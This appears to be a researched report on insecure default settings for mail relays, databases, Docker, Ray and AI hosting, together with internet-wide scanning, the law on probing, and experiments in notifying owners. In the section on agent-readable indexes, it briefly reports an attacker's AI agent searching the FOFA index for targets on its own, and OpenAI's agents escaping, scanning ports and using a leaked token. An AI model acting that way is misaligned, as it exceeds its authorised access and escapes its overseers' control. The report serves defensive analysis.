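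An owner who wanted the old behaviour had to add a feature called "promiscuous_relay". Owners could also choose narrower exceptions, such as relaying for every machine in their domain or for a list of named domains. Without these, owners whose mail stopped working might have reopened their servers to everyone. Lindberg describes a salesman who connects a laptop through a local internet provider while travelling. His company's mail server won't relay his mail because it comes from an unfamiliar address. Shapiro and Allman planned to solve this in the next version by letting users log in to the mail server, which could then relay for them from anywhere.

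Shapiro and Allman usually introduced radical changes to Sendmail gradually because so many sites depended on it, but they hurried out version 8.9 because users badly wanted its anti-spam features. In a later essay, *Sendmail*, Allman regrets keeping an awkward format for the settings file to avoid disrupting the installed base, which was then probably a few hundred machines. Changing it later would have disrupted far more machines. An open default is likewise easiest to change while a product is young.

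Lindberg's recommendations, published as RFC 2505 in February 1999, required mail software to be able to refuse unauthorised relaying. They suggested a rule that refused everything it did not explicitly allow, but let administrators decide which protections to switch on. Sendmail already shipped with relaying closed, but the recommendations did not require this. Postfix, a newer rival to Sendmail, was also closed by default.

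The new default cannot have started the decline in open relays. In the Internet Mail Consortium's surveys, the share of mail servers that were open relays fell by almost a third between January and July 1998, when Sendmail 8.9 had been out for only two months. Administrators who cared about the problem could act before that release, because Sendmail was already distributing sample anti-spam rules. The default probably contributed more to the later fall, as less attentive owners upgraded. But the refusal to relay was set in the configuration files supplied with 8.9, so an owner who installed the new program and kept an old configuration file could still have an open relay.

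### Databases and caches

MongoDB, a popular database, once listened on every address and required no login by default. A user, Roman Shtylman, reported this in early 2012, and according to SecurityWeek the developers took more than two years to address it. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!* finds the open default in versions as late as 2.4.14, a maintenance release of April 2015.

Several groups counted open MongoDB servers around that time. Students at Saarland University found about 40,000 in February 2015, according to Dissent's *Despite warnings earlier this year, tens of thousands of databases continue to leak* (2015). The Register's *Misconfigured Big Data apps are leaking data like sieves* (2015) reports a count by the Swiss security firm BinaryEdge. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* repeats the company's earlier search. In January 2017, when intruders were seizing open databases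 for ransom, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers and found that intruders had already seized half of them. The seized servers had almost certainly been open, and some of the others may have been too.

| Date | Open MongoDB servers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | About 40,000 | Saarland students, in Dissent |
| July 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan |
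| August 2015 | More than 39,000 | BinaryEdge, in The Register |
| December 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | At least 28,000 | Rapid7, servers seized for ransom |

Only Shodan's two counts come from the same source, and they show the number of open servers rising by more than 5,000 after the default had closed. In July, Shodan thought the new default might solve the problem by itself. By December, the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, which did not listen on every address by default and ran on 3,010 of them. Versions 2.4.9, 2.4.10 and 2.4.14, which still listened on every address by default, together accounted for another 7,038.

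Shodan suggests that many people were changing the new default, or had upgraded and kept their old settings files. Also, until version 3.6 in late 2017, only the official Linux packages made MongoDB listen only on localhost by default, because the restriction was in the settings file that came with them. If somebody started MongoDB without that file, it still listened on every address.

BinaryEdge also counted more than 8,000 servers for Elasticsearch, a search engine that companies run on their own data. Version 2.0, released in October 2015, made Elasticsearch listen only on localhost by default. Fifteen months later, Rapid7 found about 18,000 reachable servers, 58% of which intruders had seized. The scans may have differed, but they show no drop in the number of exposed servers. A login was a paid extra until 2019, so many owners who let other machines connect had no free way to lock the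 server itself. Version 8.0 turned the login on by default in 2022.

BinaryEdge's survey found 35,330 servers running Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for fast access, without a login, according to SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015). In 2016 Redis introduced a "protected mode". If the owner has set neither a password nor an address to listen on, Redis answers connections from other machines only with an error that explains how to fix this. Censys still found about 39,000 Redis servers without a login in September 2022, but these were only about one in nine of the Redis servers it could reach. The new default may therefore have prevented many exposures, even though the total did not fall.

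Memcached, which also keeps data in memory, had the largest count in BinaryEdge's survey, with more than 118,000 exposed servers. Shodan found in December 2015 that the developers' default settings made memcached listen on every address, while the Linux distributions it checked had changed this to localhost in their packages. The exposed servers were therefore probably set up by people who had built memcached from source code. In 2018, after attackers used open memcached servers to flood websites with traffic, the developers changed the default settings to turn off UDP, the protocol those attacks relied on. Strangers could still connect over TCP to any memcached server that listened on every address.

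All these products were spreading quickly, and we can't tell from the counts what would have happened without the new defaults. The counts do show that a closed default can fail to reduce the number of open machines for years. One reason is that several of the changes restricted only the listening address. *NoSQL Breakdown*, a 2020 study, found that most databases of this kind still accepted connections without authentication by default. An owner who changed the listening address, perhaps to connect a second server, therefore removed the only barrier.

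### Compute and AI software as shipped

Most current compute software listens only on localhost when installed directly on a computer. Products differ more in whether they also require a login.

| Product | Who can connect by default | Login by default |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's control interface | Programs on the same machine | None over the network, unless the owner sets up certificates |
| Jupyter | Programs on the same machine | Random token |
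| Ray's dashboard | Programs on the same machine | None |
| Ollama | Programs on the same machine | None |
| OpenClaw | Programs on the same machine | Token or password |

Docker has been trying to stop owners from opening its interface to the network without protection. In its notes for version 26, Docker announced that remote connections would need TLS, which encrypts traffic and can let both sides prove their identity with certificates. From version 27, the program was supposed to refuse to start without it. By version 28.2, Docker had moved the planned removal of unprotected connections to version 28 and still listed them as deprecated, meaning discouraged but not yet removed. Docker's main documentation also lists them as deprecated, but a Docker security page says they are forbidden and the program will not start. Either way, the change affects only owners who upgrade, and more than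 half of the exposed interfaces Shadowserver found in 2022 were running software over three years old.

Docker's record is fairly encouraging. It is one of the most widely used programs on servers, yet scans find only about 500 exposed interfaces. An owner has to change a setting to expose the interface, and few seem to do so carelessly.

Ray's makers defend the missing login on the grounds that the surrounding network should keep strangers away. They also do not regard a request to run code as an attack, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. In 2023 Anyscale, the company that developed Ray, called the missing login a long-standing design decision but said it intended to offer one later as an extra layer of security. Version 2.52 added a login in November 2025, but owners have to switch it on.

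The defence is reasonable for a company with a well-run private network, where a login would add little protection. But it assumes that every owner has such a network, and the attacks on exposed Ray clusters show that some do not. Redis's developers also argued that their program was meant for trusted networks, but they still introduced protected mode, which owners on private networks could switch off.

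Ollama's default settings suit one person using a model on their own computer. To use the model from another device, the owner changes one setting so that Ollama listens on the network. Ollama has no built-in login, so an owner who wants to control access has to put another program in front of it or restrict it with a firewall or a private network.

Software that connects AI agents to tools and accounts is newer, and some of its makers have changed their defaults quickly. Coder's mux server, which people use to run coding agents, used to give full access to anyone who could reach it if the owner had not set a token. *refactor* (ThomasK33, 2026) describes a February 2026 change that makes the server generate a random token in that case, so access now requires a token even if the owner does nothing.

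The MCP server from commercetools, a shopping-software company, had a more dangerous default. If a caller sent no token, the server used its own, so a stranger could act with the owner's permissions. commercetools (2026) removed this default in June and warned customers that programs relying on it would stop working. The server now rejects callers without a token. A library from fal, a company that hosts AI models, still accepts requests without authorisation by default. According to a comment in its code, this is for backwards compatibility and may change.

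Unlike these software makers, companies that host other people's programs can change existing installations. Cloudflare used to give customers' programs public preview addresses by default. Some customers had switched off the main public address without realising that the preview address still worked. Cloudflare's *Preview URLs now default to opt-in* (2025) describes a one-time update that closed the preview address wherever the main one was already off. Visitors now see a page explaining the change, and the owner can reopen the address with one switch. The update probably broke very little, because it affected only programs whose owners had already tried to close them.

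### How defaults are undone

A container image, the ready-made package Docker uses to start a program, often has different default settings from the program itself. Inside a container, "localhost" means the container, not the whole machine. A program that listens only on localhost cannot answer requests from outside its container, so image makers commonly set it to listen on every address. Ollama's official image does this. Nobody outside can connect until the owner publishes the port, which tells Docker to pass on traffic from the machine's network address. But the usual command for publishing a port opens it on all the machine's addresses, and people copy that command from installation guides. An owner who follows the instructions exactly can end up with an open server, even though Ollama's own default is localhost.

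A firewall may not protect a container's published ports, because Docker writes its own firewall rules to make them work. Baeldung's example sets a common Linux firewall to deny all incoming traffic, then starts a web server in a container with a published port. Outside traffic can still reach the server. Owners can stop Docker from writing these rules, but Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* warns that this will probably break the containers' networking. Publishing the port only on localhost is safer and takes a few extra characters in the command.

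Before version 28 of Docker, other machines on the same local network could sometimes reach container ports that the owner had never published (Docker, 2025). Linuxiac's *Docker Engine 28 Strengthens Container Security* reports that the new version blocks this access by default. A bug in versions 28.2.0 to 28.3.2 then undid some of the protection for published ports. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2025-54388*, reloading one common firewall program erased Docker's blocking rules, and Docker failed to restore all of them. Owners who had chosen the safe setting of publishing ports only on localhost had little chance of noticing that other machines with a network route to the containers could now reach those ports.

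Cloud companies also supply ready-made machine images and installation guides. Rapid7 found in 2017 that a large share of the exposed databases were in the cloud, and that most of the cloud companies it looked at did not offer database images with secure defaults. Some had no guide to securing the databases, or linked to one that no longer existed. Shodan suspected that cloud companies updated their images too rarely, so customers kept installing old versions with old defaults. When a developer makes a default secure, the change reaches all new users only after everyone who repackages the program adopts it.

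AI coding assistants may be adding to the problem. Many tutorials and container examples have programs listen on 0.0.0.0, and an assistant trained on them is likely to do the same. Listening on 0.0.0.0 is also the quickest fix when a user cannot connect from another computer, and the user may notice only that the program now works. Nobody seems to have measured how often assistants do this, or whether they do it more often than people.

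A hosting platform can protect users from such code by keeping the whole server off the public internet. Since April 2026, Bitrix24 has created each new server on VibeCode, its platform for building applications, with no public address and every port closed. According to Bitrix24's *Black Hole servers* (2026), a program on the server opens an outgoing connection to the company's gateway, which checks each visitor's permission. If an assistant writes a program that listens on every address, strangers still cannot reach it directly. The owner can open the server later if company policy allows it.

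### The application on Modal

A better default might have prevented the July incident. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had published an open endpoint that let anyone use the customer's sandboxes. The endpoint received the programs and the sandboxes ran them. Modal says that sandboxes are never open to unauthenticated traffic by default, but that statement covers only the sandboxes, not the endpoint.

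One way to put an application on the web through Modal is a Web Function. Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens*, documentation from June 2026, shows that Web Functions were open to the public unless a customer added a login, and Modal's *Proxy Tokens* shows that this was still true in December. It is not publicly known which kind of endpoint the customer used. If it was a Web Function, leaving out the login setting was enough to make it public. The case for blaming the customer alone is therefore weaker than Modal's statement makes it seem.

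Two newer Modal products, Servers and Endpoints, require a login by default. Modal introduced both on 23 June, about two weeks before the agents found the application, according to its *Python SDK Release Notes* (2026). By requiring a login only for new products, Modal avoided breaking its customers' existing applications. Leaving Web Functions open is also practical because customers use them to receive automatic messages from other companies' services, which may not be able to send a Modal token.

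Requiring a login for Web Functions by default would have helped only if the exposure was an oversight. A customer who had forgotten to restrict access would have found out when the first request failed. But if the customer wanted to serve strangers, they would have switched the login off, and the agents would have found the same open application.

An organisation can also look for an explicit open-access setting and forbid it. Modal's December documentation describes a control that lets workspace managers block anyone from deploying endpoints that don't require a login. The June documentation does not mention this control. It could help a university or company whose staff deploy applications without asking, but it would not stop a researcher who manages their own workspace from allowing open endpoints.

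Modal could also close existing Web Functions, as Cloudflare did with its preview addresses. This would be riskier for Modal, because Cloudflare had a sign that the owners wanted their programs closed. Modal cannot tell from the settings whether a Web Function without a login is a mistake or a working public service.

### Legal duties

The first laws on secure defaults dealt mainly with household devices. Since April 2024, for example, the UK has banned makers of connected consumer products from giving every unit the same default password. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted later that year, covers most software and connected hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU.

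The Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's risks and, where relevant, to supply it with a secure default configuration. They must also protect it from unauthorised access, for instance with a login, and limit the ways outsiders can attack it. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different default only for a tailor-made product. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

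These requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then must meet them only if someone substantially modifies them later, so the law, like any new default, will reach old machines slowly. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in any of their products, including older ones.

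Much of the software that runs on exposed endpoints is open source, which the Act regulates less strictly. A volunteer who contributes code has no duties, and free software is generally exempt if its developers do not make money from it. A foundation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use counts as a "steward". It must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it does not have to ship secure defaults and cannot be fined. A company that sells a product based on the same software has the full duties of a manufacturer, and must check the open-source components it includes.

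Ray could therefore fall under different rules depending on who supplies it. Anyscale gave the project to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, and the foundation would probably count as a steward for the free version. A company that sells its own product containing Ray would have to justify any missing login in its risk assessment. The company could argue that the product belongs on a private network, but the Act also requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable uses, and exposure would be hard to call unforeseeable after two widely reported waves of attacks on exposed clusters.

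The Act would probably not have applied to the application on Modal. It covers online services mainly when they are part of a product, such as the server a phone app depends on. A researcher who puts up a website that runs code has not normally placed a product on the market. Cloud platforms fall under a separate EU directive, NIS2, which requires them to manage the risks to their own systems but does not specify whether a customer's new endpoint should be open or closed by default.

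## Scanning for exposed endpoints

Many old machines stay open after defaults change, so somebody has to find them and tell their owners. Open relays were fairly easy to find, because a test message showed whether a server was open.

### The relay test

In February 1999 a New Zealand network engineer ran the same kind of test as the Internet Mail Consortium on 3,751 of the country's mail hosts. Each message contained a random key that identified the server it had come through. Within a day and a half, 1,208 of the hosts (32%) had relayed a message, including 72 under the government's domain.

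Another 269 servers accepted the message but later returned it as undeliverable. Counting them as open would have raised the share to 39%. Even without them, 32% was probably too low, since some servers were out of order and some messages were still on their way. The engineer did not publish the names of the open servers but offered to tell administrators about their own.

The test used a server exactly as a spammer would, but sent only one short message. Server owners objected when someone repeated the test often and published the results.

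### ORBS

The Open Relay Behaviour-modification System (ORBS) tested mail servers and put the open ones on a blocklist. Allisat's *ORBS* (1998) called the system's operators vigilantes and reproduced their answers to common questions. The operators said they listed a server only after a test message had come back through it, and that if none came back, they tried again every six hours for three days.

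In January 2000, ORBS listed one of the Mozilla software project's servers, and endico (2000) copied the notice into the project's bug tracker in *fix open relay on lounge and other mozilla.org machines*. By then ORBS was running up to 17 tests on each server, because a server that refuses an ordinary outside recipient address may accept one written to look local. It retested open relays at least once a month and retested closed ones every three to six months.

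Accounts differ on how the blocklist ORBS chose which servers to test. Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001) describes ORBS's operator, Alan Brown, searching the internet for relays. One administrator told Salon that ORBS had tested his closed server for 45 minutes at a time and come back weeks later. Another said the tests continued after he had explicitly refused permission. Vierling (2001) maintains in *Blackhole lists* that ORBS tested a server only if it had sent mail to a spam trap or a user had requested a test. Both accounts could be true, since an owner would not know that a stranger had requested the test. MAPS, a rival blocklist publisher, avoided this dispute by waiting for spam before it tested a server.

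Brown also listed servers that blocked his tests, whether or not they were open relays, so people who used the list also refused mail from closed servers. Hilliard (1998), in *ORBS*, complained that the list included an Irish provider's servers because customers with open relays sent outgoing mail through them. In February 2001 ORBS split its data into separate lists so that subscribers could refuse mail only from direct open relays.

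That May, New Zealand's High Court ordered Brown to take two internet providers off the list. Griffin's *Anti-spam watchdog lives on in UK* reports that both said they had no open relays. The ORBS website closed at the start of June, but Out-Law reports that other sites kept publishing the ORBS list of about 94,000 servers.

The test itself seems to have been sound. Vierling disliked much about ORBS but never had a problem with the open relays its tester found. The worst disputes were about owners who did not want Brown to test their systems. Today's large scanning organisations let such owners opt out, and few do. Censys leaves out the networks of 39 organisations, about 0.03% of all IPv4 addresses.

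### Trying every address

*Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian et al., 2024) describes ZMap, a free program released in 2013 that made it practical to scan the whole IPv4 internet. ZMap sends each address a small packet to request a connection on a chosen port. It tries the next address without waiting for an answer, and it keeps no record of which addresses it has tried.

ZMap visits the addresses in a scrambled order so that no network receives a burst of packets. To reach each address exactly once without keeping a list, it uses a prime number, p = 2³² + 15, slightly larger than the number of IPv4 addresses. It multiplies the current number by a fixed number g, divides the result by p and uses the remainder as the next number. With a suitable g, every number from 1 to p − 1 comes up once before the sequence repeats. For p = 7 and g = 3, for example, the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. ZMap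 skips any number that does not correspond to an address it should scan.

An ordinary gigabit connection can send 1.488 million probe packets a second, enough to try one port on all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in about 48 minutes. Trying all 65,536 ports at that speed would take about six years, but many programs use unusual ports. Only 3% of web services, for example, are on port 80, the standard port for the web.

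IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, far too many to try one by one, so even a fast scanner has to narrow down where machines are likely to be. *XMap* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast IPv6 scanner that the team first released in 2020. Censys mostly finds IPv6 addresses by looking up domain names it already has.

An answer to the first packet does not prove that a program is running at the address, because firewalls and similar equipment sometimes answer for machines behind them. A scanner needs a second step to find out what, if anything, is running. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company of the same name does this. Its scanner first waits to see whether the machine sends anything, then tries the protocol that normally uses that port, followed by other common ones. If a web request produces a mail server's error message,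 the scanner has found a mail server. Censys then compares the replies with about 10,000 known patterns to identify the product and version.

Loose matching can greatly inflate totals. In August 2024, Shodan listed about 216,000 machines as running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers, but only about 2,600 were running it. Shodan had been looking for two common words in the replies on one port. The comparison comes from a competitor of Shodan, but Durumeric and colleagues checked the machines by trying to complete a CODESYS connection.

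They also put 100 decoys on Google's cloud to measure how quickly the scanners would find them. The median time was under six hours for Censys and about two and a half days for Shodan. Censys estimates that it finds 97% of services on the 100 busiest ports but only 62% across all ports.

### Who receives the results

Shadowserver publishes totals but sends the details only to people responsible for the machines. More than 6,900 subscribers, including national governments, receive free daily reports on their own networks. Before sending any reports, Shadowserver checks that the subscriber has authority over the addresses or domains they cover (Shadowserver, 2022). ORBS similarly let administrators register a network and get a list of its open relays.

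Censys sells data access to companies and governments and gives it free to approved researchers. It once showed all its data to any non-commercial user, but some companies put the data into their own products, and it worried about attackers. By default it now withholds much of its data on industrial control systems and software vulnerabilities.

Shodan has run a public search engine since 2009. Abidi and Chelbi (2025) connected it to AI agents. They report in *Shodan MCP Server* that programs can look up known software flaws on Shodan for free but need a paid key to search for machines.

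### Proving that a stranger can run code

For an exposed endpoint, the equivalent of the relay test would be to run a tiny program on it, perhaps one that prints a number. This might use even less of the machine's resources than relaying an email does, but it would still be an intrusion. Durumeric and colleagues write that internet scanners, unlike attackers, cannot run unsafe code to check for weaknesses.

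Criminals have already tested exposed clusters by running jobs on them. The group behind the second ShadowRay campaign probably had a more accurate list of usable clusters than any researcher, because the group had run its job on every cluster listed.

Researchers have to infer this from weaker evidence:

| What the scanner sees | Why the machine may be closed after all | Why it may be open after all |
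|---|---|---|
| A version number without a login | Other requests may need a login | The scanner may not recognise the product |
| A login page or a refusal | – | The password may be blank, or other pages may have no login |
| A list of tools or containers | A filter may block commands | The list may leave out some functions |

How reliably a version check identifies endpoints that strangers can use depends on the product. The version replies that Shadowserver counts are fairly good evidence for Docker, because an unprotected Docker interface normally accepts every kind of request from anyone who can reach it. Some owners add a filter that lets monitoring programs read information but not start containers, and a version check would wrongly count those interfaces. A Jupyter server returns its version to anyone, even when it requires a token for everything else, so its reply would be almost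 no evidence that a stranger could use it.

A scanner could also have wrongly recorded the application on Modal as closed if the application checked its API key for only some requests and the scanner tried one of those.

Even a cautious probe can cause damage. Censys once sent a correctly formed request that triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and had to stop the scan while Juniper prepared a fix. Nobody can be sure that a test program will be harmless on every machine that accepts it.

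The owner can run the conclusive test without any of these problems, so an outside scan only has to be good enough to justify sending a message. If the scan is wrong, the owner wastes a few minutes, whereas a mistaken blocklist entry could cut off a machine that isn't exposed.

### Applications that share an address

A scanner that has only an IP address cannot reach an application that a cloud platform identifies by hostname. The scanner gets an error or the platform's own page, even if the application runs code for anyone.

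Censys finds these applications by collecting names from web redirects, records of past DNS lookups and certificate transparency logs. The logs are public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If a platform uses one certificate for all names under its domain, the logs do not show the names of individual customers' applications. Censys may then learn of an application only if somebody links to it or looks it up in a way that appears in the DNS records Censys collects.

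Even if a scanner knows a site's name, it may miss what the application does. Censys fetches a site's front page, and fetches other pages if it recognises the software, so it may miss a custom application that accepts programs at another page. It also revisits named sites only about once a month, compared with at least once a day for services it finds by address, so it could easily miss a site that is online for a week.

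The hosting platform already has the names of its applications, so it can list every one that accepts public traffic, identify those with the platform's login switched off, and check whether they start sandboxes. It may also detect sudden changes in traffic, such as a code-testing application starting to contact paste sites and Hugging Face thousands of times a day.

These records may not show every login, because a customer may have built one into the application itself. The platform could check whether requests without credentials succeed, but customers may not want it to inspect their traffic that closely. It knows who its customers are, so it can at least ask them. In 2001 Gibbs, who ran mailing lists and received more than 200 spam messages a day, suggested that domain registrars regularly test their customers' mail servers and inform the owners. A cloud platform could do the same for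 its customers' endpoints, and it has much better information than a registrar.

It still has to look: in July Modal acted only after Hugging Face had got in touch.

### The law on probing

Laws against unauthorised access rarely mention scanning. The legality of a test depends largely on whether an owner who doesn't require a login has given everyone permission to use the machine.

People have also argued about whether it is acceptable to probe other people's mail servers. *Relays, Blacklists, and Laws* (2001) compares an open mail port to a mailbox at the front door, which invites people to deliver mail. Some supporters of ORBS, a blacklist of open mail relays, had suggested sending its tests through other servers if an administrator blocked them. Schwartz (2000), in *vger rejecting messages from mediaone (ORBS is evil)*, thought that getting around a block like this would almost certainly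 break US computer law. The two views are compatible if an open port counts as an invitation until the owner withdraws it.

An owner may also welcome some strangers and not others. In *more on Champ.Mitchell*, Farber (2002) passed on a complaint from John Gilmore, an internet activist who ran an open relay on purpose, that the Open Relay Database had no permission to send its tests through his site. Another subscriber, Brett Glass, replied that the burden on Gilmore was negligible. The owner of a public code-running service could likewise accept students' programs but object to a scanner's.

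The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. In 2000 a federal judge in Georgia rejected a claim under the Act over a port scan that had done no damage. In 2022 an appeals court found that the Act's ban on unauthorised access probably does not cover websites that anyone can visit without a login. That case was about copying public profiles from LinkedIn, so it offers limited reassurance to someone who wants to run a program on an open cluster. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but computer owners can still sue.

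Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to get past a password, so a researcher who runs a test on a stranger's notebook server with no login could still be at risk of prosecution.

Some governments have allowed official scans. Japanese law forbids logging in with somebody else's password, but in 2018 Japan made a five-year exception for the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology and later extended it. Since February 2019 the institute has tried common passwords on internet-connected devices in Japan. When a password works, the institute gives the device's address to the internet provider, which contacts the owner.

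The EU's NIS2 Directive is more restrictive. It lets national incident-response teams scan the publicly accessible systems of "essential" and "important" organisations, such as energy companies and cloud providers, for insecure settings. The scans must be non-intrusive and must not disrupt services, which seems to rule out running a program. The provision does not cover hobbyists' servers or most small companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has scanned internet-facing systems across the country since 2022, while the US agency CISA has offered free scans to organisations that sign up.

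Japan's exception is the closest model for a conclusive test of exposed endpoints. A similar law could let one agency run a single published, harmless program on machines that appear to accept code from anyone. This would distinguish usable machines from those that reject code from strangers, although some decoys would run the program too. The law would not authorise tests on machines in other countries, and Docker interfaces and Ray clusters are spread around the world.

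### Indexes that agents can read

People have long worried that a public list helps abusers. In *ARIN whois* (1999), a mail administrator accuses ORBS of giving spammers targets and says abuse of his organisation's relays began after ORBS listed them.

AI agents can now search such lists themselves. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, recovered records from 7 May 2026 of an attacker's agent. The attacker had connected it to FOFA, a Chinese index similar to Shodan, through a tool that turned plain-language requests into searches. Unit 42 found no further instructions from the attacker after the initial task. University of Texas RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says the researchers could see so much because the agent had started a file server that exposed its home directory to the internet.

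Closing the indexes would hinder most criminals only slightly, because they can scan a port across the whole IPv4 internet in under an hour. The malware of two botnets includes the scanning tool ZMap. The SANS Internet Storm Center saw scans for MCP servers that also looked for AI assistants' configuration files and open language models. The scanned machine was an ordinary web server that had none of these.

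An escaping agent may depend on an index more than a criminal does. OpenAI's agents could make only limited web requests through Artifactory, which might be enough to query a search engine but not to send packets to billions of addresses. Scanning is also conspicuous, and many cloud providers forbid it. The monitoring alert that OpenAI received on 27 June was about agents scanning ports inside its research network. But once an agent controls a machine with unrestricted egress, it can scan from there and no longer needs an index.

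Restricting access would also hurt defenders. Most public counts of exposed AI systems come from Shodan or Censys, and more than 500 research papers had used Censys by January 2025. Durumeric and colleagues find it hard to decide who should have access, since most applications come from students and independent researchers with no public record. Some malicious users have gained access through the research programme. Censys now gives applicants it is unsure about delayed data, or data with the most sensitive parts removed.

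A sensible compromise would let anyone see totals and check their own network, but require an identified account to search for machines that run code. Censys already does something like this for AI agents that use its MCP server, where every request needs a personal token and goes into an audit log. An agent could use a leaked token, as OpenAI's agents did on other services, but the log would help investigators see what it had searched for.

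Other indexes might not adopt the same rules. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that FOFA lists about 403 million working services, compared with 730 million for Censys, so an agent that Censys turned away could still find many machines through FOFA. An AI developer could put all of these indexes on its own blocklist, with exceptions for agents whose tasks require them.

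## Notifying owners and pressing them to act

An owner who learns that strangers can run code on their machine may have little reason to stop them, because an agent's scripts use some spare processor time and the damage happens at somebody else's company. Owners of open mail relays also had little reason to act until other mail servers began rejecting their mail.

### The FTC's letters

In May 2003 the FTC and officials from several US states, Japan, Australia, Canada and Chile wrote to the administrators of 1,000 open relays in at least 16 countries. According to Tech Monitor, the agencies had the letter translated into 11 languages and included a web address with links to instructions for closing a relay. Individual blocklists held around 200,000 relays at the time, so the letter went to the administrators of about one relay in 200.

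The next campaign, in early 2004, was much bigger. The FTC and 36 other agencies in 26 countries wrote to tens of thousands of owners of "potentially" open relays and proxies. They appealed mainly to the owners' interests, warning that spammers could overload a server and damage a company's reputation. The FTC's announcement mentions the 2003 letters but not how many relays closed as a result.

People who dealt with spam complaints had doubts. In the mailing-list discussion *Operation 'Secure Your Server'*, Edwards (2004) wrote that the abuse team at the internet provider Easynet had received one of the FTC's notices in May 2003. After much research, the team found that the machine had been an open relay in May 2002 and that somebody had secured it then, a year before the notice arrived. In the same discussion, Tillotson (2004) wondered whether the agencies would write to "Giuseppi's Corner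 Shop (who can't fix it), or the ISP (who can)".

### Experiments with email

Some owners would have fixed their machines without being notified, so researchers can measure a campaign's effect only by comparing the owners it notified with owners it did not. They began doing this on a large scale in 2014, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a software flaw that let strangers read the memory of many web servers.

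Three weeks after the disclosure, researchers still found about 589,000 vulnerable machines. They left out devices whose owners probably had no way to install a fix and looked up the rest in WHOIS, the public register of who holds each internet address, which gave them 4,648 email addresses for reporting abuse. They emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the contacts in the first half had fixed at least one machine, compared with 26.8% in the half not yet emailed.

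Seventeen of the recipients answered a survey. All of them had known about Heartbleed and tried to fix it, but they had missed some machines or did not control them directly. For them, the useful part of the message was the list of addresses.

The researchers did not write to Amazon about the roughly 30,000 vulnerable machines on its addresses, because Amazon does not manage its customers' machines. Finding the customer who left a cloud endpoint without a login is difficult, because WHOIS usually names the cloud company instead. WHOIS can be wrong in other ways too, and *'I'm the mess that you wanted'* (Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2026) checks its accuracy against what organisations themselves report.

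*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) covers cases closer to exposed compute. One group was about 46,000 industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, many using protocols with no login. Another group had firewalls that blocked strangers on IPv4 but let them in on IPv6. The most effective message went directly to the network's abuse contact and included full instructions. Even then, at most 18% of contacts fixed anything within two weeks, about 11 percentage points more than in the control group.

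Most of that effect came in the first few days. Li and colleagues wrote again a month later to some of those who had done nothing, but the second message made no difference. Messages translated into the recipient's language worked less well than English ones, perhaps because some recipients suspected that a translated message from an American university was phishing. Six recipients replied that their firewall settings were intentional, and the owner of a public code-running service might reply the same way.

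The messages had no measurable effect on a third group, owners of machines that attackers were already using to flood other people's websites. These owners had probably received warnings before, and the attacks hurt somebody else. The same would be true of many owners of exposed endpoints.

In a separate experiment in early 2016, researchers reported flaws in 44,790 websites and tracked where their messages got lost. Most of the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a program for building websites. Depending on the site, the researchers wrote to standard addresses at the domain, the registered owner, the hosting company or a national response team. Recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%). About 40% of the people who read a report then fixed the problem, so the main obstacle was getting the reports read.

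Reaching site owners through their hosting companies was unreliable. The five companies hosting the most affected sites, 2,082 in total, opened none of the reports. Another company threatened to sue the researchers' university. A few told customers that their websites would go offline unless they fixed the flaw quickly. The researchers explained the misunderstanding to those companies and removed the sites from the experiment, so the threat's effect is unknown.

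### Cutting off the connection

Internet providers can send a warning that is much harder to miss. Some quarantine customers who have an infected or vulnerable device, redirecting their web browsing to a page that explains the problem. Until they leave quarantine, these customers can reach only that page and a short list of useful sites, such as online banks.

*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes how a European provider handled 1,688 customers who, according to scans, had open services that attackers could use to flood other networks. The provider dealt with these cases one day a week, and its quarantine held only 100 customers, many of them there for other reasons. When quarantine was full it sent emails, and when it had sent enough emails it did nothing. Whether a customer was quarantined, emailed or left alone therefore depended largely on chance.

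*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 123 customers with devices infected by Mirai, a program that builds botnets, to three groups of about 40.

| Problem | Fixed without a message | Fixed after an email | Fixed after quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, after 8 days | 26.8% | 39.5% | – |
| Exposed control systems and firewall errors, after 2 weeks | About 7% | At most 18% | – |
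| Old WordPress versions, after a month | 23.3% | 25.1 to 26.5% | – |
| Flaws particular to one website, after a month | 2.2% | 8.6 to 16.8% | – |
| Open services on home connections | 53% | 75% | 87% |
| Mirai infections, after 2 weeks | 74% | 77% | 92% |

The percentages can be compared only within a row. For Heartbleed and the control systems, a contact counted if one of its machines was repaired, even when it was responsible for hundreds. In the two studies of home connections, a customer counted when the problem stopped appearing in scans, which also happened when someone unplugged a device or took it to a friend's house. Restarting a device also removes Mirai, so many infections ended without anyone trying to fix them.

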